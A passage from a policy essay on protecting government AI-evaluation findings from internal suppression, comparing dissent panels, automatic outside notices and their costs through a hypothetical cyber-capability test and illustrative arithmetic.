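No alert seems to have become public by late 2026. That is weak evidence that the panel has never sent one, since Article 90 does not require publication. An alert could also have achieved little before August, when the Commission's main enforcement powers took effect.

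The alert is poorly suited to exposing suppressed findings because the panel of outside scientists sends it to the AI Office, which could itself be withholding the result. The Act also gives AI Office evaluators no explicit right to take a disputed finding to the panel. Still, if an official ignores a reasoned alert from recognized experts, there is a record of it. The procedure would be much more useful to inspectors if they could ask the panel to look at a result, and if every alert also went to the European Parliament.

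### One finding under three arrangements

Suppose the evaluator from the earlier example finishes her test on a Monday morning, and the developer plans to release the model at noon on Friday. The model again scores 12 out of 20, against a threshold of 10. Her superior suspects the model copied five of the solutions, and he changes "passes" to "approaches" without checking the logs. A more senior official must decide by Friday whether to warn network defenders and ask the developer to wait.

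Both of them are partly right. The model copied two solutions, not five. Without those two tasks, it scores 10 out of 18, or 56 percent, which is still above the threshold.

| | Management chain only | Recorded dissent with a fast panel | Automatic notice to an outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday noon | Evaluator and superior know the score | Evaluator and superior know the score | The outside body also has the score and the threshold |
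| Monday evening | Only they know about the changed word | Everyone who must sign, and the senior official, has both versions | The outside body learns of the change and the reason given |
| Wednesday evening | Other agencies have read "approaches" | The senior official has the panel's result, 10 out of 18 | The outside body is asking questions, but nobody has checked the logs |
| Friday noon | The senior official believes that the model fell short | The senior official knows that it passed, and has answered in writing | The senior official has read "approaches", and the outside body has an unchecked score |
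| A year later | An old draft may survive | Congress can request the file | A record exists outside the agency |

If the management chain is the only reporting channel, the wrong answer stands even though nobody has lied. The superior had a plausible doubt and meant to look at the logs the following week. Findings are probably lost this way more often than through deliberate suppression.

The panel does best by Friday because no other arrangement has anyone check the logs. But it works only if the evaluator is willing to object and three qualified people can reach a view in about two days, and neither is certain. Even the NRC's quickest non-concurrences, which need no panel, averaged 7.5 business days. The panel could be faster only if the agency had chosen and cleared its members in advance, gave them the logs at once, and asked them only whether the model passed the threshold as written.

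The automatic notice would not depend on anyone's courage, because the testing body's records staff would send it whenever a score crossed the threshold and again whenever someone changed the rating. Its weakness is that the outside body, perhaps the leaders of both parties on a congressional committee, would receive a score it cannot judge. If the superior had been right about all five solutions, the committee would have spent the week worrying about a model that was actually below the threshold.

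The notice and the panel work better together. On Monday the committee would get the score, marked as disputed and unreviewed. On Wednesday it would get the panel's answer at the same time as the senior official. Ignoring the panel would be risky because the committee would already have the notice, and the panel's answer would keep the committee from relying on a raw score. A direct-reporting clause would have to cover both messages, or a superior could hold them for review.

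The other safeguards support this sequence. A ban on altering final reviews keeps the evaluator's "passes" in the file for the panel to examine. Protection against retaliation matters on Monday afternoon, when she decides whether to object. An inspector general can later find out whether the superior's doubt was sincere. Protecting the director's job would also help, but the Supreme Court has made that hard to guarantee, so the procedure should work even if the director wants to please the president.

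None of this stops the release, because under today's voluntary system the senior official can only issue warnings and make requests. ARI suggests that developers halt deployment by default while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. A testing agreement could include a similar promise to wait for the panel, a delay of only two days.

### How many warnings would a second channel save?

The following numbers are invented. They show how the arithmetic works, not how often anything happens at CAISI or AISI.

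Suppose a testing body evaluates 40 models a year, and two of them (5 percent) are unsafe. Its tests detect 80 percent of unsafe models and wrongly flag 10 percent of safe ones. Superiors stop half of all warnings, true or false. A second channel, such as a dissent procedure or an outside notice, gets 80 percent of the stopped warnings through.

| Warnings per year | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by the tests | 1.6 | 3.8 |
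| Delivered by managers alone | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Added by the second channel | 0.64 | 1.52 |
| Delivered in total | 1.44 | 3.42 |

Over ten years, the second channel would deliver about six true warnings that superiors had stopped, and about 15 false ones. The chance that a decision-maker hears about an unsafe model would rise from 40 to 72 percent. Each extra true warning comes with about 2.4 false ones, so the channel is worth having if missing a true warning does more than 2.4 times as much harm as passing on a false one. This condition seems easy to meet when a false warning leads to a few days of extra checks and a missed one could lead to a serious cyberattack. It would be harder to meet if every warning delayed a valuable product by months.

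The least realistic assumption is that superiors stop true and false warnings equally often, because a good manager catches mistakes. Suppose instead that superiors stop 70 percent of false warnings and only 20 percent of true ones. The same channel, which passes on everything it receives, would then mostly undo their work. Each year it would bring back 0.26 true warnings and 2.13 false ones, or about eight false for each true.

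In the earlier case where superiors stop half of all warnings, a panel could check each stopped one. If it let through 80 percent of the true warnings and only 25 percent of the false ones, the yearly total would rise by 0.64 true warnings and 0.48 false ones. A panel that can tell good findings from bad therefore improves the result much more than a faster or wider alarm would.

The gain also depends on the share of warnings that superiors suppress, which nobody knows. If they suppressed only a tenth of all warnings, the channel would help about one more true warning get through every eight years.

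### What a second channel would cost

**False alarms** do more harm as they accumulate. In the example, 70 percent of warnings are false with or without the second channel, but the number that reach the senior official nearly doubles, from 2.7 to almost five a year. An official who has received several false alarms may stop reading the warnings. Besides using a panel, the testing body can state the margin of error on every notice and publish a yearly count of how many warnings proved correct.

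More readers also mean more chances of a leak. Keeping dangerous details in an annex with fewer readers, as proposed earlier, deals with most of the security risk but not the financial risk, because news that an unreleased model has failed a government test could still move a developer's share price or disrupt its plans to sell shares. Each notice should therefore go to a short list of named people, with a log of who opened it. Some risk would remain, which is a reason to keep the outside body small.

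NRC staff file only about ten formal cases a year, which suggests that managers worry too much about strategic dissent. Some risk remains, since an evaluator who thinks that nobody should build frontier models could object to every clearance, and Hastings-Woodhouse admits that staff with the power to halt training might use it for sabotage. Requiring each objection to identify a test, a result and a threshold would help, because a panel can't check a claim like "this model frightens me". The channel should be equally open to evaluators who think a rating is too harsh. Otherwise it will only push ratings to be harsher, and it will be no use when an administration wants to punish a developer it dislikes.

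The procedure could make people less honest. If every draft might end up in Congress, evaluators may stop writing down half-formed worries, and managers may comment by phone instead of in writing. The notice should therefore start only when the evaluator declares her review final, which leaves earlier drafts private. A manager could respond by pressing her never to finish. A fixed time limit, after which the latest version counts as final, would prevent that.

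Losing access to models is the most serious drawback while testing remains voluntary, because a developer that fears automatic notices can stop sharing its models. In the example, developers would have to withdraw models from 18 of the 40 evaluations before the second channel delivered fewer true warnings than managers alone. This figure assumes that safe and unsafe models are equally likely to be withdrawn. If developers withdrew the two unsafe models first, there would be no true warnings to deliver.

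Nguyen and colleagues propose multi-year agreements covering both access and funding, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. This would protect a testing body after one embarrassing result, though perhaps not in the next negotiation. Only compulsory testing, which OpenAI and Amodei propose, would fully solve the problem, and it requires a law. Until Congress passes one, under a cautious version of the channel, developers would learn in advance what a notice contains and receive a copy.

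The democratic objection is that unelected technicians could overrule elected leaders. It has some force against Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, which would give a board of experts binding authority over major steps in a project. Such a board might also fail in court if the president could not dismiss its members. The objection is much weaker against a panel that only answers a technical question, because the senior official could read the panel's result, clear the model anyway and sign a statement of the reasons, as British ministers do when they overrule their officials on spending.

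An outright halt should require more than an evaluator's finding. ARI would let only senior officials in named posts order one, and the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The evaluator would supply evidence that a judge could examine, which is another reason to keep her original wording.
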